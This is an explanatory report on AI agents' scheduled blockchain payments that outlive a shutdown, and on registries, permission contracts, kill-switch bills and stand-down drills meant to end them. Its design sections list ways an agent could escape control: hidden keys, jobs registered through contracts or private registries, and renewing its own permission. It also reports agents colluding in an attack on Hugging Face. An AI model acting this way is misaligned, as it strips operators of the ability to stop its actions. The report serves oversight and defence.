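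FOCIL would protect a leftover job as it would a dissident's donation, because its inclusion lists apply regardless of who set up a transaction or why.

### What the company could ask for

| Measure | Who has to agree | How fast | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on Ethereum | Most builders, relays or validators | Adds seconds or minutes, not a stop | Jobs in the same transaction also wait |
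| Permanent exclusion on Ethereum | Validators who cast more than half the votes | No precedent in the Tornado Cash case | Other validators lose blocks, and the chain could split |
| Rewriting Ethereum's record | Nearly all operators | 33 days in 2016 | The chain split |
| Freeze on a chain like Sui | Enough of about a hundred validators | Hours | Small, if they freeze only one address |
| Halt of a small chain | Its main validators | Hours | Everybody stops |
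| Refusal on Base or Optimism | The sequencer's operator | At once, until somebody goes through Ethereum | Small |
| Stablecoin freeze | The issuer | Quick once it agrees | Anyone else with money in the contract |

The company has no practical way to have the Monday job blocked if it runs as the agent built it, in ether on Ethereum. Some parties could delay the payment, but stopping it would mean putting the whole network at risk over 2.45 ETH. Validators on Sui could block such a payment in an afternoon, but they acted there in response to an undisputed theft of about $220 million. A company that regrets a contract with its designer has a weaker case and a much smaller loss.

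The stablecoin freeze is the only measure in the table that a court could plausibly order for a sum this size. The company would need to sue the designer or persuade a judge in his absence, which could easily cost more than 7,350 USDC. A freeze is also possible only if the agent paid in a token that somebody can freeze.

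## Finding every job an agent has scheduled

Every way of ending the Monday payment, from cancelling the job to freezing its money, requires an ID or an address. The company has neither until somebody learns the job exists. Most of the information is public, but an operator has to know where to look and which addresses to look for.

### What the registry shows

Anyone can read Chainlink's registry without a key and without paying for gas. One function, *getActiveUpkeepIDs*, returns the IDs of active jobs a page at a time, and another, *getUpkeep*, returns the details of one job. pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for software written in the Go language, lists the fields for version 2.1. On the Wednesday when the company switched off its agent, the Monday job's entry would have included:

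```
target:        the payment contract
gas limit:     100,000 units
admin:         the agent's address
balance:       about 4.98 LINK
amount spent:  about 0.02 LINK
last run:      a block from Monday morning
paused:        no
```

The registry balance leaves out the 2.45 ETH because that money sits in the payment contract, so an employee who ranked jobs by registry balance would put this one near the bottom. The target can also be misleading. If a job uses Chainlink's time schedule, its target is the small scheduling contract, and the employee has to read that contract to learn which function it calls.

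Chainlink's web app lists recent jobs with their status, registry and balance. Each job also has its own page with the owner's address, the total spent and the trigger.

Finding the jobs that belong to an address is harder. No function that pkg.go.dev lists for version 2.2 returns the jobs of a given admin, so a program has to read every job and check its admin. For a registry with 5,000 active jobs, that means 5,000 calls to *getUpkeep*, which are free but slow.

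The operator can also search the registry's event log. Programs can search a log directly by any field that the developer has indexed. In Chainlink's code for version 2.1, the registration event contains the admin's address but doesn't index it, so the operator has to download all the registration events and filter them. The events for adding money and for transferring the admin role do index addresses. Searching the deposits would probably miss the Monday job, because the agent's only deposit went through the registrar. Searching the transfers would show whether the agent had ever handed a job to somebody else.

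An operator should check both the list of active jobs and the registration events, because each has gaps. The active list leaves out cancelled jobs, which may still hold LINK, and apparently also paused jobs, which the admin can restart. The registration events cover cancelled and paused jobs, but a job moved from an older registry produces a different event that doesn't include the job's admin.

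### The lookup tool and the spreadsheet

Chainlink did this work for its customers as part of closing Automation. Its cancellation guide has a lookup tool that takes an admin address and finds the job IDs in a public spreadsheet, the Chainlink Automation Upkeep ID Registry. Chainlink recommends the tool to customers who have lost access to the admin wallet's session or whose job doesn't appear in the web app.

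The search needs only the agent's address, so a company that had wiped the agent's key could still find the Monday job, although it couldn't cancel the job. For 500 agents, an employee could compare the whole spreadsheet with the company's list of addresses instead of searching for each one. The designer or a stranger could run the same search.

The guide gives no date for the data, so the spreadsheet may lack recent registrations or changes of admin. Chainlink could also take the spreadsheet down, whereas the registry's entries will stay on the blockchain. The tool finds jobs only by admin, so if the agent had named the finance team's address as admin, a search for the agent's own address would return nothing.

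### Listing the agent's jobs

An operator who knows the agent's addresses can build an inventory in six steps:

1. Start with the known addresses, then add every contract they created and every address they sent money to. A private key gives the same address on all Ethereum-compatible blockchains, so check each one, including blockchains the agent was never meant to use.
2. Read the transactions that each address sent. Look for new contracts, calls to keeper services and payments in LINK. Read the events as well, because a transaction can reach a registry through another contract.
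3. Search every version of the Chainlink registry on each blockchain for these addresses, both as admins and as targets. Include the company's own addresses.
4. Log in to any accounts with services that keep their own records, such as KeeperHub and the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE).
5. On Flow and Hedera, look for calls that these addresses or contracts have queued.
6. Read the code of each contract that still holds money, and check whether outsiders can start any of its functions. Also look up token allowances, which let a contract take tokens from somebody else's wallet.

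For the weekly payment, the company starts with one address. Its history shows a transaction that created a contract and put 2.6 ETH into it, and another that sent the registrar a request with 5 LINK. The lookup tool returns one job ID. The contract's code shows that anyone can call *pay*, so the inventory needs separate entries for the job and the contract. If the company recorded only the job, it could cancel it and think the payments had stopped, while the designer could still collect 49 payments.

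The fourth step is easier on CRE than it was on Automation, if the company has the right login. CRE's public registry groups workflows by owner. On 23 April, Chainlink's *CRE CLI v1.12.0* (2026) introduced *cre workflow list*, a command that lists the workflows in all of an organisation's registries. According to Chainlink's *Workflow Commands*, it gives each workflow's name, ID, owner, status and registry, and hides deleted workflows unless the user asks for them.

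A similar command, *cre workflow get*, checks a single workflow and by default searches only the registry named in that workflow's settings. Chainlink's *Registry Commands* describes an option for searching all registries. An employee who relied on the default could miss a copy that the agent had deployed to another registry.

### What the search can miss

An agent can create a new private key in a fraction of a second without leaving a record on the blockchain. The new address usually becomes visible when it receives money for gas. If the agent sent it 0.5 ETH from its known wallet, the first step would find the address and any jobs it had registered. If the money came through an exchange, the blockchain would show only the exchange's wallet as the sender, and the company would need the exchange's records to link the address to the agent. The link would be just as hard to find if a customer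 paid the new address directly.

A search can also miss jobs created through another contract. Gelato's *New Feature* (2023) names Yearn, Zed Run and Coinshift as customers that used contracts to create tasks. To see those tasks in Gelato's app, a customer had to add the contracts' addresses to a watchlist, so tasks from contracts the customer didn't know about stayed hidden. Tasks created this way also cannot have names, according to Gelato's *Smart Contract*, which made them hard to recognise.

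If the agent calls a contract that registers a job in the same transaction, the event appears in the agent's history. But the agent might also create a contract that registers a new job each time somebody calls it, and a keeper might make the first call a month after the shutdown. The agent's address would have no transaction for that registration, and the job's admin might be the contract rather than the agent. The operator could find the job only by watching what the agent's contracts do after the shutdown.

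Open jobs don't have to be listed in any registry. Some, such as those in the EventWarden design, are advertised to callers through a shared contract, and Keep3r has its own marketplace. Otherwise, the only sign of an open job is a contract that holds money and has a function that pays whoever calls it. The sixth step finds such a contract if the agent created or funded it from a known address.

Records kept off the blockchain are harder to find. CRE offers a private registry on Chainlink's own machines. According to Chainlink's *Deploying to the Private Registry*, a customer deploys a workflow there with a login session or an API key (a password for programs) and sends no Ethereum transaction. The workflow's owner is an address that belongs to the organisation, not to anyone's wallet. An agent with the company's API key could therefore schedule the Monday payment without signing anything,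 and its blockchain history would show no registration.

The company could find that workflow by listing its organisation's workflows. There would be few entries to check, because the private registry holds only three workflows per organisation by default and Chainlink has to enable access. But if the agent had opened an account in another name, the company couldn't list that account's workflows. It would have to notice the payments and work backwards from the receiver contract to Chainlink.

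An outsider who is losing money to a scheduled call can use the same method to trace it from the target contract to the job and its admin. Because the admin is pseudonymous, the outsider learns only an address.

### Interrupting the service to see what stops

Another way to find forgotten jobs is to stop them for a few hours and see who complains. System administrators call this a scream test. Chainlink planned three interruptions each for Functions, its service for running code and fetching internet data on behalf of contracts, and for Automation. All times are US Eastern:

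| Service | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Thursday 18 June 2026, 9:00 to 13:00 | Monday 22 June, 6:00 to 14:00 | From Wednesday 24 June, 9:00 |
| Automation | Wednesday 15 July 2026, 9:00 to 13:00 | Wednesday 22 July, 9:00 to 17:00 | From Monday 27 July, 9:00 |

The Functions dates come from a preview version of Chainlink's documentation, which says the interruptions were meant to help identify subscriptions (prepaid accounts that pay for a customer's requests) that were still active and had not moved to CRE. Chainlink's live page confirms the June closing date. Chainlink's Automation notice lists interruptions that follow the same pattern but gives no reason for them.

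Chainlink published these schedules in advance, so they show which jobs the method could have caught but don't record which jobs surfaced. An hourly job would have missed several runs in even the shortest interruption. A daily job had a one-in-six chance of coming due in a four-hour interruption and was certain to come due in a 24-hour one. A weekly job at a random time had about a 19% chance of coming due in at least one of the three Automation interruptions, counting the overlap between the two Wednesday interruptions once because they started at the same hour. For a monthly job, the chance was about 5%.

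The three interruptions would have missed the Monday payment, because none of them covered 09:00 UTC on a Monday. Even a job that came due during an interruption might have run once the nodes returned, and a payment that arrives a day late may not prompt anyone to investigate.

The method also depends on somebody noticing that a job has stopped. If the company's website stopped updating, an employee would look into it. If a leftover job stopped, whoever benefited from it would notice first. The designer might email the company to ask about his money, and the company would then learn about the job. If the job only moved money between two of the company's own accounts, possibly nobody would write.

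A company can learn more from an interruption by comparing records than by waiting for complaints. It could list the regular transfers from every contract connected to its agents and check which ones were missing on 27 and 28 July. A transfer that happened daily except during the interruption probably depended on Chainlink. The comparison works only for addresses the company already watches, but it can show which service to contact.

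For Functions, searching the public record was more direct. Chainlink's web app listed recent subscriptions with their admin addresses, balances and consumers (the contracts allowed to use each subscription). An operator could look for its agents' addresses there without waiting for anything to fail.

### Agent identities and signing logs

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. The operator registers an agent in an identity registry, which issues a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it, and the entry can include a wallet address. Two other registries hold feedback from clients and the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

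These entries could give a company with 500 agents the list of addresses it needs for the first step. An outsider could look up a job's admin and perhaps find out who runs the agent. Researchers could also compare registered wallets with Chainlink's spreadsheet of admins to get a first estimate of how many jobs AI agents had created.

The estimate would include only registered agents and their declared wallets. An identity entry doesn't list an agent's jobs or show whether the agent is still running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. They also warn that someone could replace the model behind an identity without changing the identity.

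Their own proposal adds checks on the model and its behaviour, and a time-limited authorisation that links each agent to a responsible person. That link would help the designer find somebody to ask about his contract. The Monday payments would continue after the authorisation expired, because the agent registered the job while its authority was valid and the keepers don't rely on that authority to run it.

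A signing log would help the company more. A separate service would hold the agent's key and record the blockchain, destination, function and inputs of every request before signing it. For the Monday payment, the log would show that the agent created the contract and registered the job. An employee could search the logs of all 500 agents at once for calls to a registrar, without knowing which blockchains the agents had used. Algithami proposes a standard format for a similar record, the Policy Decision Record, which would let an auditor verify how a policy was applied to an agent's transaction.

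The service would have to log the messages an agent signs as well as the transactions it sends. In some wallet designs, the agent signs a request and another party submits it, so the transaction appears under that party's address.

Even a complete log covers only the keys the service holds. It would miss a key the agent created for itself, a workflow the agent deployed with an API key, and a job one of its contracts registered later. The log also records the agent's requests, not which jobs are still running. Keepers sign the calls to *pay*, so the log would have no entries after the Wednesday of the shutdown, even though the designer would still be paid every Monday.

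## Building scheduled jobs that stop with the agent

The company has to search for the Monday job because it gave the agent a wallet without deciding how the agent's jobs would end. Most ways of deciding that in advance take little work. They differ in how much keeps running after a shutdown, and several work only if the agent can't bypass them by creating its own contract.

### Admin rights held by people

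Naming a person's address as job admin removes the lost-key problem. But Chainlink's registrar accepts any admin address in a request, so telling the agent which one to use is not enough. The company can take the choice away with a small contract that makes the request on the agent's behalf:

```
function schedule(target, trigger):
    require the caller is the agent
    require the agent has fewer than 5 active jobs
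    require the target was made from a company template
    register the job, with admin = the company's shared wallet
```

The shared wallet is a multi-signature wallet whose keyholders are employees. The agent's own wallet must also be a contract that lets the agent call only *schedule* and a few other functions. With an ordinary address, whoever has the key can sign any transaction, so the agent could call the registrar directly.

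The company pays someone to write and check this code, and pays a little extra gas at each registration. It also needs employees available when a job has to change.

The measure fails if the company treats the admin role as control over the money. An admin can stop the keepers' calls, but the designer can still call *pay*, so the payment contract needs its own limits. The shared wallet must also exist on every blockchain where the agent works. In 2022, the Optimism Foundation sent 20 million tokens to an address supplied by the trading firm Wintermute. Wintermute's multi-signature wallet had that address on Ethereum, but Wintermute had not deployed it on Optimism, and a stranger did so first.

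### Small balances and spending caps

Suppose a finance employee sends the payment contract 0.2 ETH before every fourth payment, instead of the agent sending 2.6 ETH at the start. On a Wednesday, the contract holds enough for three, two, one or no payments, depending on the week. That averages 1.5 payments, or 0.075 ETH, compared with the 2.45 ETH that the agent left behind.

The 13 transfers a year would cost a little over 0.003 ETH in gas at 12 gwei. Remembering to make them is the larger burden, because a forgotten transfer means the designer gets his money late. After that has happened twice, somebody will be tempted to send a year's money at once or to schedule the transfers with a keeper. Scheduling them would create a second leftover job that funds the first.

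A cap on the agent's wallet limits how fast the agent can commit money, but not the total. An agent limited to 0.1 ETH a week could still put 5.2 ETH into contracts over a year. The company therefore needs a second limit on the amount held in contracts the agent created.

Token allowances, which let a contract spend tokens from someone else's wallet, can defeat both limits. Some apps ask for an unlimited allowance so that users only have to approve once. If the agent's wallet had given the payment contract an unlimited allowance, the contract could keep paying whenever anyone refilled the wallet. An allowance for exactly four payments would prevent this.

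### Expiry dates and short-lived signing permissions

Chainlink's registration form has no field for an end date, so the date has to go in the contract that the job calls:

```
function pay():
    require now < endDate
    require now - lastPaid > 6 days
    lastPaid = now
    send 0.05 ETH to the designer

function refund():
    require now >= endDate
    send the remaining balance to the company's main wallet
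```

Anybody can call *refund*, because it can send the money to only one address. A company that has lost all its other keys could still get its money back. If the developer leaves the function out, any money left on the end date stays in the contract permanently.

A job with a fixed end date can keep running after the agent stops. If a contract schedules 12 payments and the agent shuts down after the third, nine more go out. A contract for fewer payments reduces that number, but somebody has to set up a new one more often.

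Operators can also set an end date on the agent's power to sign. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent credentials that expire, its own identity, and only the permissions its task requires. On a blockchain, the agent can have a temporary key, often called a session key. The company's contract wallet accepts that key's signature for a list of functions until a set time, such as Friday at 18:00, and the company issues a new permission each week.

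After the expiry, neither the agent nor a thief with its key can register new jobs through that wallet. The Monday job would continue, because the keepers sign its transactions. Switching off the agent doesn't stop transactions it has already signed. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date, so an agent could sign one on Tuesday and give it to somebody to send a month later. A contract wallet checks the permission when the request arrives, so a request signed on Tuesday would fail after the permission expires on Friday.

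If the company uses a program to renew the permission every week and doesn't turn that program off along with the agent, the key never expires in practice.

### A list of allowed calls

The receiving contract can hold a list of the calls it will pass on, as the ready-made receiver for the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE) does. To approve a call, someone sends the receiver a *setCallAllowed* transaction with the target contract's address, a four-byte code that identifies the function, and the value *true*. Chainlink's sample transaction used 35,400 units of gas, or about 0.0004 ETH at 12 gwei.

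Sending the same transaction with *false* should withdraw the approval. The next report that attempts the call would then fail with a *CallNotAllowed* error. The company could do this without the agent's key and without knowing which workflow was sending the reports, as long as the receiver accepts changes from an address the company controls. Before the agent starts work, an operator should check that the receiver's code accepts those changes and includes the list. The function printed in Chainlink's migration guide passes on a call to any address except a blank one, so a developer who copied only that excerpt would leave out the list.

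A list of approved functions does not limit amounts or frequency. Approving *pay* is safe because the amount and recipient are set in the payment contract's code. Approving a function that takes the amount as an input would allow a transfer of 50 ETH as well as one of 0.05 ETH.

The list also covers only calls that arrive through the receiver. For the list to apply to the designer too, the payment contract would have to reject every caller except the receiver. The contract would then stop working if CRE closed, as Gelato and Automation did, so the company would need a way to name a new receiver or withdraw the money.

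### Stop functions held by several signers

A stop function lets the company end the payments directly, however the call arrives, but it is hard to choose who can use it. A person quoted by Computer Weekly warned that a shutdown button at an AI company becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal it, fake the order or hold it for ransom, and asked who answers for a false alarm that takes down something critical. Both problems apply to a stop function in a contract.

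Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but slows a shutdown. Suppose five employees each hold a key. Each has an 80% chance of being reachable on a given evening and a 2% chance of having the key stolen within a year, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance the company can act that evening | Chance thieves can act within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | About 10% |
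| Three of five | 94% | Under 0.01% |

A company can get most of both benefits by splitting the power to stop payments. Any one employee can pause the payments for a week, but three must sign to end them and send the balance to the company's main wallet, whose address is fixed in the code. A thief with one key could then delay the designer's money but not take it. A pause that anyone can lift later also avoids what happened to the Parity wallets in 2017, when a stop function destroyed code the wallets shared.

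Marino and Juels suggest that the other signers on an agent's wallet could be "more-trusted agents" instead of people. That may work while everything is running, but if the company shuts down all its agents with one command, the signers stop too, and no signer is left to approve the stop.

### A permission that lapses

All the measures so far leave something running unless a person acts, or end on a date that has nothing to do with the shutdown. The default can be reversed, so that the contract pays only while the operator keeps renewing its permission. One contract can hold the permissions for all of a company's agents:

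```
contract Permit:
    function renew(agent):
        require the caller is the operator's address
        validUntil[agent] = now + 14 days

    function revoke(agent):
        require the caller is one of five named employees
        validUntil[agent] = now

contract WeeklyPayment:
    when created:
        require now < Permit.validUntil[supplierAgent]

    function pay():
        require now < Permit.validUntil[supplierAgent]
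        require now - lastPaid > 6 days
        lastPaid = now
        send 0.05 ETH to the designer

    function recover():
        require now > Permit.validUntil[supplierAgent] + 28 days
        send the remaining balance to the company's main wallet
```

The check at creation is needed because an agent without a permission has an expiry date of zero, which would let anybody call *recover* as soon as the money arrived.

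In the running example, an employee renews the permission every Friday at noon. The agent makes its third payment on a Monday, and the company switches it off two days later. The permission was last renewed on the Friday before that payment, so it runs until noon on the Friday of the week after the shutdown. The next Monday's payment goes out, but the one after that fails, leaving 2.40 ETH in the contract. Four weeks after the permission lapses, anyone can send that money back to the company.

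If an employee calls *revoke* on the Wednesday, no further payments go out. The lapse is for cases where nobody remembers to revoke, nobody has the key, or nobody knows the job exists.

That last case is the main advantage over an operator's other options. By not renewing one permission, the company ends every payment whose contract checks it, including payments it doesn't know about, and it needs no job ID, admin key or inventory to do so. Losing the renewal key also stops the payments, whereas losing a key in Chainlink's registry left a job that only the registry's owner could cancel.

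The renewal period sets how long the payments outlast the agent, and also how much forgetfulness the contract tolerates:

| Permission lasts | Payments after the Wednesday shutdown | Fridays in a row the employee can miss before a payment fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 1 | 1 |
| 28 days | 3 | 3 |
| 91 days | 12 | 12 |

The last two columns match because each missed renewal the contract tolerates is also a week in which it pays without anyone's approval. Changing the period can't improve one without worsening the other, so *revoke* is worth having as well.

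A renewal uses roughly 30,000 units of gas, so renewing weekly at 12 gwei costs about 0.019 ETH a year. Renewing 500 agents one by one would cost more than 9 ETH a year, so a large company would renew many in one transaction or use a cheaper network.

The design can fail in several ways. An employee who tires of renewing by hand every Friday may schedule the renewal with a keeper, which would then continue after the agent is shut down. The agent may obtain the operator's key and renew itself. It may also write a payment contract without the check, which is why the *schedule* function accepts only targets made from a company template. None of this helps if the agent has another, unrestricted wallet.

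The permission test also needs to run before the keepers send a transaction. If only *pay* tests the permission, a time-based Chainlink job will keep calling it every Monday, and the registry will charge for each failure. If *checkUpkeep* runs the same test, the nodes won't send the transaction. On Flow or Hedera, where each run schedules the next, a failed run ends the cycle, so renewing the permission a day late would not restart the payments.

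The designer also gets a weaker promise, since the company can now end the contract by doing nothing. He can at least read the expiry date on the blockchain to see how long his money is secure. As with any contract the company can end, he should still be able to collect what he has already earned.

Some jobs should not stop with the agent. Suppose the agent had scheduled a daily check that adds collateral to a company loan when the existing collateral loses value. If the permission lapsed during a crash, the lender's contract would sell the collateral at a discount, and the company could lose far more than the job cost to run. The lapse should instead trigger a safe action, such as repaying the loan from money set aside, or hand the check over to a person.

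### Research on stop functions

Contract law has established tools for changing or ending an agreement. In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016), Marino and Juels argued that these tools often fail when the agreement is a program. They proposed standards for replacement tools and applied those standards to Ethereum.

The weekly payment shows why one stop function may not be enough. Terminating the contract ends future payments, so the designer keeps 0.15 ETH and the company gets back 2.45 ETH. Rescission, which contract law uses for agreements that should never have existed, puts both sides back where they started. The designer would have to return the 0.15 ETH, but no function in the payment contract can take it from his wallet. A developer who wants rescission to work has to hold payments for a while before releasing them. Modification, such as lowering the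 weekly amount, needs a variable that both sides can agree to change.

Developers can no longer delete established contracts on Ethereum, so a stop function there has to be a test inside the code, like the one in *pay*.

Oshani Seneviratne's *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (2024) compared the ways of ending a contract on nine platforms, including Ethereum, Solana, Cardano, Sui and Hyperledger Fabric. The methods ranged from termination conditions that the developer writes in at the start to contracts whose code can be replaced later. Stop functions are therefore feasible but not portable. An operator whose agent works on Ethereum and Solana needs a different mechanism for each, and has to test on each whether an employee can stop a job.

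Proposals specifically for agents appeared in 2025 and 2026. Besides spending limits, shared wallets and stop functions, Marino and Juels suggest reversible transactions and proof of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, when a payment looks unusual. Reversal would need a token designed for it, because ETH transfers are final. They also want researchers to study how agents might trick people into approving requests without thinking. The Monday contract would be a hard case for human approval even with an honest agent. A manager would probably approve a request to send 2.6 ETH to a regular supplier, and could not tell from the amount that the money can't come back.

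*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents write contracts under rules that people set. People write the foundational contracts, which agents cannot alter. Agents may write the contracts for particular tasks and choose budgets and deadlines. The system automatically freezes an agent's work when a threshold set by people is crossed, even if nobody is watching. Every agent must be traceable to a responsible person.

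A company could adopt only the division of powers, with the agent choosing the designer, the amount and the schedule, and the template fixing the permission check and the refund address. A freeze threshold is triggered by behaviour that seems wrong, and paying the same designer 0.05 ETH every Monday looks normal. A permission that lapses without renewal would still stop those payments. The rules bind only agents that work inside the system, however, and an agent with a second address on the same public blockchain could create contracts outside it.

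None of these proposals has a record of use to judge it by, and Allen and colleagues leave open which defences would work.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

European law already requires stop functions in some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. These contracts must be robust, have access controls and include a way to terminate or interrupt their operation, in particular to prevent them from running again by accident. The duty falls on the vendor of an application that uses smart contracts or, if there is no vendor, on a person whose business involves deploying them for others. That party must assess the contract against the requirements and issue a declaration of conformity.

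Accidental further runs are the problem with a leftover job, but Article 36 does not cover the Monday payment, because the designer sells design work rather than data and the agent created the contract for its own company. The article could apply if a software vendor sold the company a contract that released a supplier's sensor data every Monday in return for payment. The vendor would then have to include a way to stop the contract. The article does not specify who should be able to stop it, so a stop function whose only key belonged to a switched-off agent might satisfy the wording on termination but be useless to the company.

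In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 of the Data Act as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital rules. The article remains law unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the deletion, so a vendor should check the current text of the act before assuming that Article 36 still applies or has been deleted. The Commission published a separate omnibus for the AI Act at the same time, and adopting that one does not affect Article 36.

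### The American bills

Two bills in the US Congress would require a "kill switch" for AI, which would shut down a model rather than stop a smart contract. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to firms that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to do four things:

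- stop inference, meaning that the model no longer produces output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a firm to take proportionate action. Serious incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A firm could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

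The supplier agent's company would not be covered, because it doesn't sell access to a model, but its model provider might be. If the provider received an order on the Wednesday after the third payment and stopped inference within the hour, the designer would still receive his money the following Monday. Inspectors who checked the provider that afternoon could correctly find that it had fully complied.

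The bill leaves some room for a wider order, because the secretary's orders "may include" the four listed actions and so could presumably include others, such as cancelling jobs that an agent had arranged. A provider could cancel them only if it held the admin keys, which is likely when it runs the agent itself and unlikely when a customer does. The bill's definition of an AI system also covers software that operates autonomously by using AI. That might include a workflow that gets an amount from the model every week, but a fixed call to *pay* uses no AI when it runs.

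Two smaller duties would help a company with leftover jobs. A provider under an order would have to preserve its telemetry, the technical records of how the system ran, which might show what jobs the agent registered. It would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and that notice would give a company reason to start looking for its agent's jobs right away.

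The bill would require the secretary to consider letting firms move operations that depend on a suspended system to a backup or an earlier version. This could keep a scheduled job running. For example, if a leftover job launched a new copy of the agent every Monday, that copy might then run on an older model.

*ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes the duty as covering models "including any AI agents". That is a fair reading for the agents themselves, but it does not extend to contracts and jobs they have already set up, which the text never mentions.

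The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the new Congress sits in January. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

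The Senate's bill is Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. As he described it, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected that as a delay.

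Senators never voted on the merits of the Senate proposal, though NDTV Profit describes it as rejected. As Kennedy describes it, the proposal would also stop the model but not the Monday job. A law aimed at leftover jobs would have to put duties on the operator, who can choose the job's admin and the contract's end date. The model's developer usually controls neither.

### Stand-down drills

An operator can test a shutdown before relying on it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to systems and stopped acting. The article argues that agents should get no access to systems until they pass the drill.

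The supplier agent would pass this drill, because after the shutdown its process has ended, its login fails and its address sends nothing. But a keeper still sends the next Monday's payment, which a check on the agent would miss. To catch leftover jobs, the drill has to monitor payments for longer than the longest gap between runs. A 24-hour check has a one-in-seven chance of seeing a weekly payment.

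Developers can shorten the wait with a private copy of a blockchain, whose clock they can move forward. A drill for the supplier agent could go like this:

1. Give the agent a wallet with test money on the copy, and ask it to do its normal work, including arranging a regular payment.
2. Stop the agent and withdraw its permissions exactly as in a real shutdown.
3. Move the clock forward a day at a time for three months. Each day, make every call that a keeper or another outsider could make.
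4. Record each transfer from a contract that the agent created or funded.

The tester has to do the keepers' work because real keepers do not serve a private copy. Jobs on KeeperHub or in CRE's private registry will not appear on the copy either, so the tester needs test accounts with those services and has to check which jobs are still active there. A three-month drill would also miss a job that runs once a year, unless somebody reads the contracts.

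Homeland Security Newswire says organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team. Its example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. With scheduled jobs, a second agent might refill the first one's contracts or hold its renewal key. A company that plans to switch off one agent at a time should therefore leave the others running during the drill, then repeat it with all of them off.

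The company can also use the drill to check its design. If the agent used the template with the 14-day permission and the drill follows the example's dates, the designer should receive one payment five days after the shutdown. The call a week later should fail, and the company should be able to recover 2.40 ETH from the 38th day. A second payment would mean that a person or program is still renewing the permission.
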